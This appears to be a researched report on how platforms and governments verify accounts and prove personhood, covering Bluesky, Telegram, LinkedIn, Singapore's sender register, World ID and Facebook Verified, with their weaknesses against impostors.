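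Shumate's argument is hard to apply to the company that runs X in Europe, which is based in Dublin and serves tens of millions of people across Europe. It has more force against the two American holding companies and Musk himself, whom the Commission made jointly liable with the Dublin company. The Commission relied on EU competition law, which treats a parent company and a subsidiary as the same business if the parent exercises decisive influence over the subsidiary. The court will have to decide whether that principle applies under the DSA and covers an individual shareholder.

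President Trump has called the fine censorship. The finding about the word "verified" is a poor example of censorship, because X can change the label and still carry the same posts. The demand that X stop misleading amplification comes closer to regulating speech, since it concerns whose replies people see first. X could probably meet that demand by telling readers when a reply ranks higher because its author paid, as platforms must already do with advertisements.

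## Official accounts, domain names and outside verifiers, 2022 to 2026

X decides which governments and companies get its grey and gold marks. Other services have let institutions verify themselves with something they already control, such as a web address, or verify their own staff.

### A domain name as a username

Every Bluesky account has two identifiers. One is a decentralised identifier (DID), a permanent string of characters that the software relies on and readers rarely see. The other is the handle, or username, that readers see. It can change, and it is always a domain name. New users get a handle under Bluesky's own domain, such as alice.bsky.social, but anyone who owns a domain can use that instead. Liu (2023), in *How to verify your Bluesky account*, cites the American broadcaster NPR, which posts as @npr.org, and US senators, who use senate.gov.

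Suppose the county hospital from the first section owns example.org and wants it as a handle.

1. An employee enters the domain in the account's settings, and Bluesky displays the account's DID.
2. The hospital's IT staff add a line of text containing the DID to the hospital's entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers use to find each domain. The line goes under the name _atproto.example.org. The staff could instead put the DID in a small file at a fixed address on the hospital's website.
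3. Bluesky looks up the domain and reads the DID there. It also looks up the account's own public record, to confirm that it lists example.org as the handle.
4. Readers see @example.org beside the hospital's name. They see no badge, because the address itself is the evidence.

AT Protocol's *Handle*, the specification for the network on which Bluesky runs, requires a domain's directory entry to point to the account and the account to claim the domain. Otherwise, an impostor could claim to be npr.org, or a prankster could point an embarrassing domain at a stranger's account and so give it an alias. The specification does not require DNSSEC, which signs directory entries, so someone able to tamper with a lookup could forge the answer. To reduce that risk, it recommends making lookups from a trusted network and from several regions.

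A hospital can give its press officer a Bluesky handle such as @press.example.org and take it back by deleting the DNS entry. Bluesky rechecks handles periodically. When a handle fails the check, the user keeps their posts and followers but needs a new handle. Letting the employer revoke the credential works better than Twitter's system, because an employer knows when its staff leave, while Twitter had to find out that an official had left office before it could remove the badge.

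Bluesky users who switched their handle to a domain name used to give up their old bsky.social name. This created a small risk of impersonation, because a stranger could claim the old name. Careful users opened a second account to hold it. Since December 2024, Bluesky has reserved each account's most recent bsky.social name for its owner.

### Linked websites on Mastodon

Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, checks a web page instead of a directory entry. A user links to their website from their profile, then adds a link on the website back to the profile, with a short tag in the page's code that marks the link as "me". The server fetches the page and, if it finds the tagged link, highlights the website in green on the profile. The username stays the same, so a reader has to open the profile to see the evidence.

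Higgins (2023), in *Bluesky, AT Protocol, and the exciting possibilities of URLs as usernames*, describes this as a difference between the web and the underlying net. The difference also affects who can get verified. A professor who can edit her own page on a university site can link it to Mastodon without asking anyone, but she would need the university's IT staff to add a directory entry for Bluesky. But control of one page is weaker evidence than control of a whole domain, especially on a site where the public can edit pages.

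An institution can also run its own Mastodon server, which puts its domain into every username. The European Commission runs one under europa.eu, so a reader can see where the account is hosted without opening the profile.

### What control of a domain leaves out

A domain check, like an ordinary website certificate, leaves readers to work out whose domain it is. Look-alike addresses fooled people about half the time in the 2006 browser experiment, and they are a danger for handles too. The AT Protocol specification warns about look-alike handles and about apps that cut off a long handle so that only a reassuring beginning shows. It advises apps not to shorten handles but does not forbid look-alikes.

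A fake account can also look more official than the genuine one. The media analyst Kat Abughazaleh posted on Bluesky as @katmabu.bsky.social, while an impostor registered katmabu.com and used it as a handle. A reader who took a personal domain as a sign of authenticity would have picked the wrong account. The domain check could not have prevented this, because the impostor owned the domain.

In December 2024 someone tried to make money from this weakness. Tedium's *Stupidest Drama Ever* (2024) reports that Conor Sen, a Bloomberg columnist, announced that a stranger had bought the domain matching his name and was trying to sell it to him. As part of the scheme, a fake account posing as Sam Parr, founder of the business newsletter The Hustle, advised Sen to pay $10,000 to $25,000 to protect his identity. When the real Parr turned up, the impostor used other fake accounts to press him to buy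 the account in his name, and Bluesky's moderators blocked the real Parr.

Bluesky banned the fake Parr after nearly a day of harassment, once Sen and Tedium's writer had complained publicly. The same person appeared to have impersonated at least five other writers and entrepreneurs or bought their domains. Sen concluded that "the domain verification thing just isn't going to work". American law has prohibited cybersquatting (registering someone else's name as a domain in bad faith) since 1999, but going to court is expensive. Verification by domain therefore shifts some of the cost of stopping impostors from the platform to the people they impersonate.

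### Impostors on Bluesky and the badges of 2025

Bluesky's user base more than doubled between October and December 2024, as people left X after the US presidential election. Many prominent people had not yet joined, so their names were available. In late November Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs a trust and safety programme at Cornell Tech, searched by hand for copies of the 500 most followed accounts. According to Indicator's *44 of the top 100 Bluesky accounts have a duplicate*, 305 of the 500 represented named individuals. At least 74 of those accounts had been copied, and there were 140 copies in all.

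Among the 100 most followed individuals, 44 had a copy, compared with about 15% of the other 205, so impostors preferred famous names. Most copies used the bigger account's picture and biography. Only 16% of the copies Mantzarlis reviewed had an "impersonation" label.

The count has limits. Mantzarlis could not always confirm that the bigger account was genuine, so he called the copies doppelgängers. Half of them had 90 followers or fewer, although 90 followers put an account in roughly the top 5% on Bluesky. He also started from popular accounts, so the count leaves out impersonators of people who had no account there, such as Kamala Harris, who at one point had 20.

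ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains* reports that Bluesky had removed about two-thirds of the copies two weeks later and had quadrupled its moderation team. The company had already acknowledged on 29 November that users wanted more than domain checks, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky plans to tackle verification and account authentication*.

On 21 April 2025 Bluesky began giving a blue badge to accounts it considered authentic and notable. More than 270,000 accounts had linked a domain by then, but users had asked for "a larger visual signal". Bluesky also let selected organisations, called Trusted Verifiers, give badges to others, so The New York Times, for example, could verify its own journalists. A verifier's own badge has a scalloped edge, and a reader who taps an ordinary badge sees which organisation granted it. People could apply from May. Social Media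 Today lists the conditions as active and secure, authentic, and notable, which are very close to Twitter's in 2021.

Klabnik (2025) explains in *Thoughts on Bluesky Verification* that a verifier issues a badge by publishing a record in its own account's data, containing the other account's DID, handle and display name. If the holder changes the handle or display name, the record no longer matches and the badge disappears. A holder therefore cannot rename an account to impersonate a senator and keep the badge, as the Washington Post's test account did on Twitter. A hijacker who leaves the handle and display name unchanged does keep the badge, as on X.

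By the end of 2025, Bluesky had 41.4 million users and 4,327 verified accounts, or about one in 9,600 (Bluesky, 2026). Domain handles were far more common, at 309,000. Bluesky had verified 3,567 accounts itself, and 21 Trusted Verifiers, including CNN, the European Commission and the City of Toronto, had verified 777. (The two figures add up to slightly more than the total, presumably because some accounts were verified by both.) The outside verifiers had verified an average of 37 accounts each, so they had taken little of the work off Bluesky.

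No published figure shows whether the badges reduced impersonation. Bluesky received 14,680 impersonation reports in 2025, out of nearly ten million reports in total. It changed its reporting categories during the year and sorted older reports into the new ones only roughly, so comparing that number with another year's would be misleading. Repeating Mantzarlis's search would be more informative, because it counts copies whether or not anyone reports them. Because so few accounts have badges, readers can learn as little from a missing one as they could on the old Twitter.

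### Telegram's verifiers and LinkedIn's workplaces

Telegram, the messaging app, introduced outside verifiers on 1 January 2025. Telegram's *Page Verification Guidelines* require a verifier to run an official bot, an automated account, that Telegram has already verified. The verifier then taps accounts or chats in a list to mark them, and taps again to remove the mark. Telegram's developer documentation, *Third-party verification*, adds that each mark comes with the verifying organisation's name and a description, which users can find in the profile.

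Telegram's design shows more clearly than Bluesky's whether the platform or an outside verifier vouched for an account. Only Telegram can give the checkmark, and each outside verifier has its own icon, which appears before the account's name. Bluesky's blue badge looks the same whether it comes from Bluesky or WIRED. But Telegram users must learn what each icon stands for, and people found even Twitter's gold and grey checks hard to interpret.

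Telegram's own checkmark depends partly on other platforms. An applicant normally needs notable verified accounts on two of seven services, among them Instagram, Facebook and Twitter, plus two press articles. A Wikipedia page can replace one of the accounts. When Twitter vetted its badge holders, this let Telegram reuse that work with little effort. Now that X and Meta sell badges, the requirement is weaker unless Telegram's staff disregard the paid ones, which the guidelines do not address. Applicants could also meet the press requirement by inventing careers, as people did to obtain Instagram badges.

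Telegram promised in *Collectible Gifts, Message Search Filters and More* (2025) that outside verification would help prevent scams and reduce misinformation, but the company has not published figures showing whether it does.

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, relies on employers for verification instead. In 2022 it had a problem with fake employees. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that the site had fake executive profiles and that the number of profiles claiming a job at Amazon fell by a third in one day, apparently because LinkedIn was removing fakes. LinkedIn introduced free verification in April 2023. Members can confirm their workplace through a company email address or a digital ID that their employer issues with Microsoft's software. They can also prove their identity with a government document, which an outside company checks.

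The scheme grew from about 18 million verified members in October 2023 to 55 million a year later and more than 100 million by December 2025. About 60% of them had confirmed a workplace and 27% had used a government document, according to *LinkedIn's profile verification push is accelerating*. A company email address shows that somebody had access to a mailbox there, which is good evidence of a job but weaker evidence of a name. A passport check is good evidence of a name but weaker evidence of a job.

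In September 2025 LinkedIn made the workplace check compulsory for anyone adding or updating certain titles, including "Recruiter" and some executive positions. Recruiters are a sensible place to start, because applicants send them personal details and sometimes money. Storyboard18's *LinkedIn tightens verification rules for recruiters and executives amid hiring scams* (2025) identified two gaps. Existing recruiters did not have to verify immediately, and LinkedIn expected fraudsters to invent titles not on its list.

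LinkedIn's published results on verification mostly concern attention. TechRadar's *LinkedIn wants every user to be verified* cites company figures that verified members get up to 60% more profile views and up to 50% more engagement. Those figures might persuade people to verify, but active members are probably more likely to verify anyway, and extra views don't show that fraud fell. The Bridge Chronicle's *LinkedIn Introduces New Verification Features to Counter Surge in Job Scams* reports that LinkedIn stopped 80.6 million fake accounts at registration in the second half of 2024. LinkedIn's filters stopped those accounts, and the figure doesn't show how many fakes got through or how many people a badge protected from fraud.

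LinkedIn also wants other sites to accept its checks, and TechSpective (2026) names Adobe and Zoom as partners. It considered the idea worth watching but argued that members deserved a clearer explanation of what they agree to when they verify. The concern was Persona, the outside company that checks identity documents for LinkedIn. If other sites rely on LinkedIn's result, a mistake by Persona will affect them too. One reader of Krebs on Security had predicted in 2022 that storing members' identity documents would end badly.

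### Government domains and Singapore's sender register

A domain name is more informative about its owner when only certain bodies can get one. Anyone can register a name ending in .com or .org, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gives names ending in .gov only to American government bodies. A reader who has never heard of a town's website can still infer that a handle ending in .gov belongs to a public body. The agency checks identity before it issues the domain, and every platform that supports domain handles can reuse that check.

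A restricted ending such as .gov helps only people who look at it. Klabnik, a programmer, has noticed posts from .gov accounts, but doubts that most people think about domains the way programmers do. An impostor can also put "gov" elsewhere in the name, as in agency-gov.com. A restricted ending shows that a public body controls the account, but not which one or whether it has authority over the subject of the post.

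Singapore applied a similar restriction to sender IDs, the names that organisations can show on text messages instead of a phone number. Fraudsters could once send texts under a bank's name, and phones would file them in the same thread as the bank's real messages. In December 2021 scammers did this with OCBC, one of the country's largest banks, and about 790 customers lost a total of S$13.7 million.

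A pilot register of sender IDs had opened in August 2021, and the government sped up the full version in March 2022. Organisations register the names they use so that others can't send texts under them. Text-message scams fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, according to a figure from the regulator, IMDA, reported by Mobile World Live. This is one of the few before-and-after figures for any scheme that verifies senders, but it probably overstates the register's effect. The comparison starts in the quarter of the OCBC fraud, when numbers were unusually high. Banks also stopped putting links in texts to customers early in 2022, which made fake texts easier to spot. Registration was still voluntary, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the compulsory version.

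Registration became compulsory at the end of January 2023 for organisations that use sender IDs. By then, more than 1,200 organisations had registered over 2,600 names, according to Mothership (2023). IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023) announced that messages from unregistered names would appear under the heading "Likely-SCAM". This was a temporary measure before blocking, because some organisations needed longer to register, as IMDA's *Factsheet on Full SMS Sender ID Registry Regime* acknowledged.

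When every legitimate organisation has to register, an unregistered name is good evidence of fraud, and the phone can display a warning instead of relying on the reader to notice that something is missing. Readers could never infer this from a missing Twitter badge, because badges were not compulsory. However, a small business that forgets to register looks like a criminal, and then cannot send texts under its name at all.

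The register does not cover ordinary phone numbers or messages sent over the internet. Apple's iMessage and Google Messages show texts and internet messages in one inbox, and scammers could set a profile name there without registering anything. In November 2025 the Singapore police ordered Apple and Google to stop accounts from posing as "gov.sg", the single name that government agencies have used for texts since July 2024, or as other government agencies. The companies could block the names or filter the messages. They also had to hide the profile names of unknown senders or show them less prominently than the phone number. The 64% figure counts only text messages, so it would not include a scam that moved from a text to iMessage.

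### Singapore's orders to Meta

Two months earlier, the police had given Meta the first order under Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act, passed in 2023. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025) explains that scammers were using pictures and videos of senior officials in fake Facebook advertisements, profiles and pages. The police had disrupted about 2,000 of these between June 2024 and June 2025. The order of 24 September gave Meta until the end of the month to strengthen its facial recognition in Singapore and to give priority to reports from users there. If it did not comply, Meta could be fined up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continued after conviction.

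A badge marks the genuine account and relies on readers to be suspicious of the others. Singapore's order instead made Meta use facial recognition to look for officials' faces in places where they should not be. This method is suited to catching fake advertisements, because a victim who sees a minister recommending an investment has no particular reason to look for the minister's real page.

In a second notice with the same title, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) reported that scams impersonating the listed officials had decreased and that scammers had switched to impersonating people who were not on the list. The ministry gave no numbers and was assessing its own order. But one would expect this switch if the order was working, because scammers otherwise have little reason to stop impersonating someone when it is profitable.

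The second order, dated 27 January 2026, extended protection to other government office holders and to anyone the police considered at high risk, including people who had reported being impersonated. It also required Meta to apply facial recognition to "notable" Facebook users in Singapore by 30 June. Each extension leaves scammers with less famous people to impersonate, which probably makes the scam less profitable. It also reopens the question of who counts as notable, which the police now partly decide.

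### Calls and private messages

Account marks do not help when the impostor never uses the official's account or a public platform. In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April someone had been impersonating senior US officials through text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The sender would build rapport, then suggest moving to another messaging service and send a malicious link. In December the FBI added that the activity went back to 2023 and had also targeted officials' relatives and acquaintances.

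According to a State Department cable from July 2025, an impostor posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the encrypted messaging app Signal, using the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left AI-generated voicemails for at least two of them.

The impostor used a state.gov address as a Signal display name without controlling that restricted domain. In an email or a Bluesky handle, software would have checked whether the sender had any connection with state.gov, but Signal lets users type whatever they like as a display name. The voice on the voicemails could not confirm the sender's identity either, because AI had generated it. The FBI recommended finding the person's phone number independently and calling it. That works for a colleague's odd request, but it is slower than looking for a verification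 mark, and a foreign minister may hesitate to question whether a message really comes from the secretary of state.

### Who chooses the verifiers

| Scheme | Who decides which issuers count | What the mark leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky domain handle | Nobody, since anyone can buy a domain | Whether the domain belongs to the person or body it suggests |
| Handle ending in .gov | A US government agency | Which public body it is, unless the reader knows the name |
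| Bluesky badge | Bluesky | Whether the owner still controls the account |
| Telegram outside mark | Telegram | How carefully the verifier checked |
| LinkedIn workplace check | LinkedIn | Whether the person may speak for the employer |
| Singapore sender ID | The government | Who sent anything outside the text-message system |

Outside verifiers can judge cases that a platform cannot, because a newspaper knows its reporters and a city knows its departments. But on Bluesky and Telegram, the platform still chooses the verifiers. The *ATmosphere Report*, a newsletter about Bluesky's network, criticised Bluesky's system at its launch because the company both picked the verifiers and reviewed the badges they granted. Klabnik compares Bluesky's list of verifiers to a browser maker's list of trusted certificate authorities. Anyone can publish a record that verifies someone else, as Klabnik did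 for a friend, but the Bluesky app displays a badge only if the record comes from an account on Bluesky's list. Other apps on the same network could use a different list or show every record.

Bluesky's review of each grant should catch a verifier's obvious mistakes, but it also makes Bluesky partly responsible for the result. It is harder to deal with a verifier that becomes careless or hostile, or that loses its account to a hijacker, a possibility raised in anderegg.ca's *Exploring the new Bluesky verification system* (2025). Bluesky cannot delete a record from another account's data, but it can stop displaying the badge. Its most drastic option is to drop the verifier from the list, which would remove the badges of every account that verifier had vouched for. WIRED had verified 69 accounts by late May 2025, and all of them could have lost their badges if Bluesky had dropped WIRED over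 one bad grant. Browser makers face the same choice when a certificate authority misbehaves.

Telegram's guidelines direct readers with questions about a mark to the profile or to the bot that granted it. Complaints about a wrong mark therefore go to the organisation that made the mistake, which is convenient for honest errors but doesn't help when the organisation acted dishonestly. The guidelines set out no penalty for a verifier that marks impostors.

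A correct badge can be contentious too. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) joined Bluesky in November 2025, and Bluesky verified its account in January 2026, before the agency had posted anything. Many users took the badge as approval. The account became one of the most blocked on the network within hours, and Eugen Rochko, the founder of Mastodon, publicly disconnected from the software that links Mastodon and Bluesky. In *On ICE, Verification, and Presence As Harm*, Laurens Hof complained that Bluesky had built a system for distributing trust and had not used it when it mattered.

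A fierce critic of ICE who writes the blog werd.io defended the badge in a response to Hof, arguing that people are better off knowing that an account really belongs to the agency. But the critic agreed that the government could have verified its own account, which would have avoided the appearance that Bluesky endorsed it. Jason Kessler's badge drew a similar objection in 2017, and it was also accurate. Outside verifiers can ease this problem only if a platform is willing to let an unpopular institution vouch for itself, and if readers notice whose name is behind the badge. Making the US government a Trusted Verifier would itself have been controversial. A handle ending in .gov would have identified the agency without any decision by Bluesky.

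## Proving that an account belongs to a human, 2023 to 2026

Unlike a government agency with a .gov address or a reporter at a newspaper, most people online have no institution to vouch for them. Many would also rather not tell a forum or a dating site their name. Several schemes therefore try to show only that a human runs an account. Engineers call this proof of personhood, and the stricter versions also limit how many accounts each human can have.

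### The proposal for personhood credentials

The most detailed case for such a scheme came in August 2024 from 32 researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and digital identity groups. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argued that AI makes online deception worse in two ways. AI can write posts, generate faces and browse a site much as a person would, so readers and websites find it harder to tell software from people. It also makes deception easier to repeat, so one person can run many fake identities. Crude bots had already been used this way in 2017, when they sent nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission about its plan to repeal net neutrality rules.

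The researchers found gaps in every existing defence. AI can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Subscription fees exclude poorer users and do not stop profitable fraud. Tools that detect AI-generated material miss a network of fake accounts that only reposts what real people wrote. Document checks collect more information than most sites need (and copies of the documents can leak, as Tea's and Discord's did). Phone numbers and email addresses are too easy to get in bulk.

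Their alternative relies on two things that AI cannot do, which are to turn up somewhere in person and to break modern cryptography. A personhood credential is a digital record showing that its issuer believes the holder is a real person. The system has to meet two requirements:

- **A limit on credentials.** The issuer gives each person at most one, and checks at enrolment whether the applicant already has one. Credentials also expire, or the issuer checks holders again from time to time, so that stolen and borrowed ones stop working.
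- **Uses that nobody can link.** The holder appears to each service under a different code. The services and the issuer cannot connect the codes to each other or to the person, even if they pool their records.

Together these would let a forum ban a person instead of an account, without learning who the person is. Today a banned troll can return with a new email address.

Any trusted body could be an issuer, including a state, a charity or a company. Adler and colleagues describe three ways for it to find out whether an applicant has enrolled before. It can rely on an existing document that people normally have only one of, such as a tax number, measure part of the body, such as the iris, or let enrolled people vouch for newcomers. Vouching is better at showing that someone exists than that they are applying for the first time, since one person may have several separate circles of friends.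 The researchers prefer several issuers to one, so that people have a choice. They accept that a person could then hold a few credentials and open a few accounts on the same site.

They list four kinds of risk. People without credentials may lose access to services. Others may speak less freely because they fear exposure, or because readers dismiss anyone who has not verified. Issuers and large platforms may gain too much power. Hackers, dishonest users, websites or the issuer may subvert the system. For example, a malicious website could falsely tell users that they must upload a passport to renew their credential.

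The paper's lead author worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, an iris-scanning project the paper discusses. The researchers thank a Tools for Humanity employee for explaining how such systems work. They endorse no particular system and disagree about whether to use biometrics.

### How to prove it without showing it

Suppose Ana enrols with an issuer and later joins a forum that allows each person one account.

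1. Ana's phone picks a secret number, her private key, and computes a second number from it, her public key. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the public key to the private one.
2. The issuer confirms that Ana is a person who has not enrolled before, and lets her add one public key to a list. It can note that it has seen her tax number without noting which key is hers.
3. When Ana joins the forum, her phone proves that it knows the private key for one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one.
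4. The phone also combines the private key with the forum's name to produce a code, called a nullifier. Ana will always get the same code on this forum and a different code on any other site.
5. The forum checks that it has not seen the code before, then opens her account.

The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A standard textbook method shows how this works with small numbers. Everybody agrees to raise 5 to some power, divide by 23 and keep the remainder. Ana's private key is 6. Since 5⁶ is 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8, her public key is 8. To prove that she knows the 6:

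- Ana picks a new random number, say 3, and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10.
- The forum replies with a random challenge, say 2.
- Ana answers with 3 + 2 × 6 = 15.
- The forum checks that 5¹⁵ leaves the same remainder as 10 × 8². Both leave 19.

Someone who doesn't know the secret, 6, can prepare a first number that works for one challenge, but not for two. Ana would have answered a challenge of 3 with 21, and subtracting 15 from 21 gives 6, so anyone who could answer both challenges would already know the secret. Real systems use numbers so large that guessing the challenge is practically impossible.

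The forum learns nothing about the secret because it could have made up the whole exchange by choosing the challenge 2 and the answer 15 first, then working backwards to the 10. The exchange convinces the forum only because Ana had to send the 10 before she saw the challenge.

Ana can use the same trick to hide which key is hers. For every other key on the list, her phone chooses a challenge and an answer in advance to make up an exchange that passes the check. The forum then picks a number that all the challenges must add up to. This fixes the challenge for her own key, which her phone has to answer using her private key. The forum sees a set of valid exchanges and cannot tell which one was real. Checking millions of them would be slow, so practical systems use more compact proofs. These must also show that the code in step 4 came from the same private key, because otherwise Ana could invent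 a new code for every account.

The method hides only the credential, so websites can still recognise people by their browsers and other traces, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. Privacy also makes a lost phone harder to deal with. If the issuer kept nothing that connects Ana to her key, it cannot tell which key to cancel, and giving her a new one could leave her with two. The researchers suggest backup codes, hardware tokens, or credentials that expire quickly enough that losing one matters little.

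### World ID

World ID, the largest system of this kind, had about six million sign-ups by July 2024, according to figures that Adler and colleagues collected. A rival, Proof of Humanity, had about 17,000 members in 2022. The researchers did not assess whether any existing system met their two requirements.

To get a World ID, a person visits an Orb, a metal sphere that photographs the face and both irises. Torpey explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026) that the Orb confirms the visitor is a unique human before World issues the ID, and that a signed copy of the face image stays on the user's phone. Apps can then ask for proof that a user has a World ID without asking for a name.

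A uniqueness check has to distinguish each applicant from everyone already enrolled, so it gets harder as the system grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons. With six million people enrolled, it would turn away about 0.6% of new applicants by mistaking them for existing users. With a billion enrolled, it would turn away about 63%. A system meant for everyone on Earth therefore needs a much lower error rate than a pilot. Errors may also fall more heavily on some demographic groups.

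World upgraded the system in April 2026. According to ChannelLife US, the new version has account recovery, support for several keys, and single-use codes, which World says strengthen anonymity. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication* quotes World's reply to doubts that businesses could rely on the system. World said that an ID no longer depended on a single device or application, and that organisations could replace a compromised key without losing access. These changes help someone who loses a phone, but easier recovery also gives a thief, or a person who has sold their ID, another way to get control of it. The security of recovery therefore depends heavily on how World checks who is asking.

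Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that people can verify with World ID by having their irises scanned at an Orb, taking a selfie or submitting a government document. Only the Orb requires them to turn up in person. Axios also reports that each company using World ID decides which level to require, so "verified with World ID" may mean anything from an iris scan to a selfie, much as "verified" has meant different things on different platforms.

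World reported in April 2026 that people had used World ID more than 450 million times (TechIntelPro's *World ID Scales Proof of Human Across Digital Platforms in AI Era* (2026)). That figure counts uses, so one person may account for hundreds. World was also recruiting users through other companies. Tinder gives verified American users a badge and five free "Boosts". World announced a product that lets musicians reserve tickets for verified humans, and the band Thirty Seconds to Mars plans to use it for part of its 2027 tour. The technology suits ticketing well because a seller can limit each fan to a few seats without knowing anyone's name.

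World has had a harder time with regulators. It began as a cryptocurrency project called Worldcoin, which gave tokens to people who let it scan their eyes. Kenya's High Court ruled in May 2025 that World had obtained consent by offering tokens, and ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. The Philippine privacy commission told it to stop in October 2025 for a similar reason, calling the payments "undue influence". Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found in May 2024 that its collection of face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive". Torpey reports that authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also blocked or suspended World, and The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman’s World* (2026) reports that Germany has taken action too. Some governments had lifted earlier restrictions by the time Adler and colleagues wrote.

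World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that users don't have to give their photos to Altman or anyone else at World, and pointed to the project's open-source code. That partly answers Hong Kong's complaint, but publishing code and designs cannot fully prove that a particular Orb has no back door. The reply also does not address the payments, which were the problem in Kenya and the Philippines.

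### Zoom's badge

On 18 October 2026 World made a badge for video meetings generally available to Zoom's business customers, which Zoom (2026) had announced in April. A user who has enrolled at an Orb opens World's app when joining a meeting, and the app compares the Orb photograph, a new selfie and a frame from the Zoom video. If all three match, the badge appears on the user's video tile. Zoom says that neither it nor the other participants receive personal data. Hosts can keep people in a waiting room until they pass the check and ask for another check during the call.

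World has promoted the badge by citing Arup, an engineering firm where an employee transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake. The check would help in a case like that because it compares the face on the screen with the participant's own Orb photograph, so a fraudster using a deepfake of the finance director would fail. If the check works, it shows that the face on the screen is the participant's real face, which is more than the badge's label, "Human", suggests. Colleagues who know the director can then recognize whether the participant is the director.

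The badge is less useful with strangers. It does not confirm a name, so a fraudster using their own face could join a call posing as the company's new auditor and still get the badge. According to SecurityBrief US, World told reporters that a match gives high assurance that the participant is the verified person "expected to be there". That holds only if the employer has separately confirmed that the Zoom account belongs to the right person.

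The badge stays on the Zoom account for 24 hours after the check by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. Someone who took over the account in that time, or who switched on a face-swapping tool after passing, could presumably keep the badge until the host asked for another check. Before approving a large payment, a host would do better to request a new check than to trust a badge from that morning. The software examines video but not audio, and Zoom's announcement doesn't include an error rate for the match.

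The list of early users is also weak evidence of demand. World named Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds among its "design partners", and Torpey points out that Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm had both bought World's token. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) describes the Zoom badge as part of a package World launched for banks, but World named no bank as a customer.

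### Facebook Verified and the selfie check

Facebook Verified, which Meta announced on 24 July 2026, uses a much lighter test, matching a video selfie to the user's profile photos. Users need no special equipment or document, so the badge can reach far more people than an Orb can. Meta says the badge means that the profile "belongs to a real person", but the match does not confirm the name on the profile or who uses the account the next day.

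AI has weakened this kind of evidence. Adler and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI tools could produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a supposed driving licence and turn a still photo into a video. NIST's guidance had suggested asking applicants to move their head or eyes to show that a video was live, but AI avatars were becoming able to follow such instructions. NIST notes that a biometric system's false match rate, the usual measure of accuracy, does not account for spoofing, so a low rate does not show that the system can resist deepfakes. Realistic video has since become easier to make. After OpenAI released its Sora 2 video app in September 2025, users quickly filled it with convincing fake videos of Altman. None of this shows how often fakes pass Meta's check, which may include defences that Meta has not described.

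In the most harmful failure, an impostor would copy a real woman's photos onto a new profile in her name, then submit an AI-generated video of her. The video would match the photos, and the impostor would get a badge that she might lack. Meta's paid badge guards against this better, at least when it relies on documents, because Meta requires the government ID to match the profile's name and photo.

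Facebook users now have several marks to tell apart. Accounts that Meta verified when the badge was for public figures and brands kept their status when the paid badge arrived. Inquirer Technology's *Meta brings back free Facebook verification* (2026) warns that the "familiar blue badge" no longer has its old meaning. EMARKETER's *Facebook's verified badge passes the trust burden to users* objects that Meta leaves people to judge whether a listing is legitimate, but Meta is right not to promise more than it checks.

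In September 2026 Babbs and Stewardson of Clean Up the Internet welcomed the badge being free and visible. They criticised Meta for giving it a vague purpose, not tied to any particular danger from fake accounts. Meta had published no targets, no information about how it handles the selfies, and no documentation beyond a short blog post.

### Britain's optional identity checks

Babbs and Stewardson wrote because section 64 of Britain's Online Safety Act will soon require the largest platforms to offer identity checks. Section 15(9) also requires them to let adults filter out unverified users. Verification is optional for users, which is the main difference from South Korea's 2007 law, and users can avoid anonymous strangers without silencing them for everyone else.

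On 10 July 2026 Ofcom published its register of the platforms to which these duties apply, which includes Facebook. The same day it opened a consultation on draft guidance, which ran until 2 October. Babbs and Stewardson tested the draft on Facebook Verified and concluded that the badge would arguably satisfy much of it. The draft "encouraged" platforms to record how they had applied the guidance but did not require them to. It suggested checking more than one attribute of a user "in most cases", which leaves room for exceptions. Babbs and Stewardson thought the badge was most likely to fail on reliability, where the draft is most detailed.

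It is unclear whether Meta intends to use the badge to meet the duty. If it does, the filter will make the quality of the check matter more, because people who switch it on may reasonably be less wary of the accounts it leaves, whereas people who ignore badges lose nothing when an impostor gets one. A weak check would let determined impostors through while the filter hid honest people who chose not to verify.

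### What 10,000 rented humans would cost

Even a perfect check fails if people lend their credentials to others. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a service lets one credential verify any number of accounts. People would verify accounts all day and hand them over to bots, much as workers already solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent per CAPTCHA. At half a cent each, 10,000 checks would cost $50.

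A limit on accounts per person changes the calculation, because the operator of a fake network has to find new people instead of reusing the same ones:

monthly cost = (number of fake accounts ÷ accounts each person can verify) × monthly rent per person

Adler and colleagues give no price for a rented credential, so the rents in this table are invented.

| Monthly rent per person | 10,000 accounts, one per person | 10,000 accounts, five per person |
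|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| $2 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| $8 | $80,000 | $16,000 |
| $50 | $500,000 | $100,000 |

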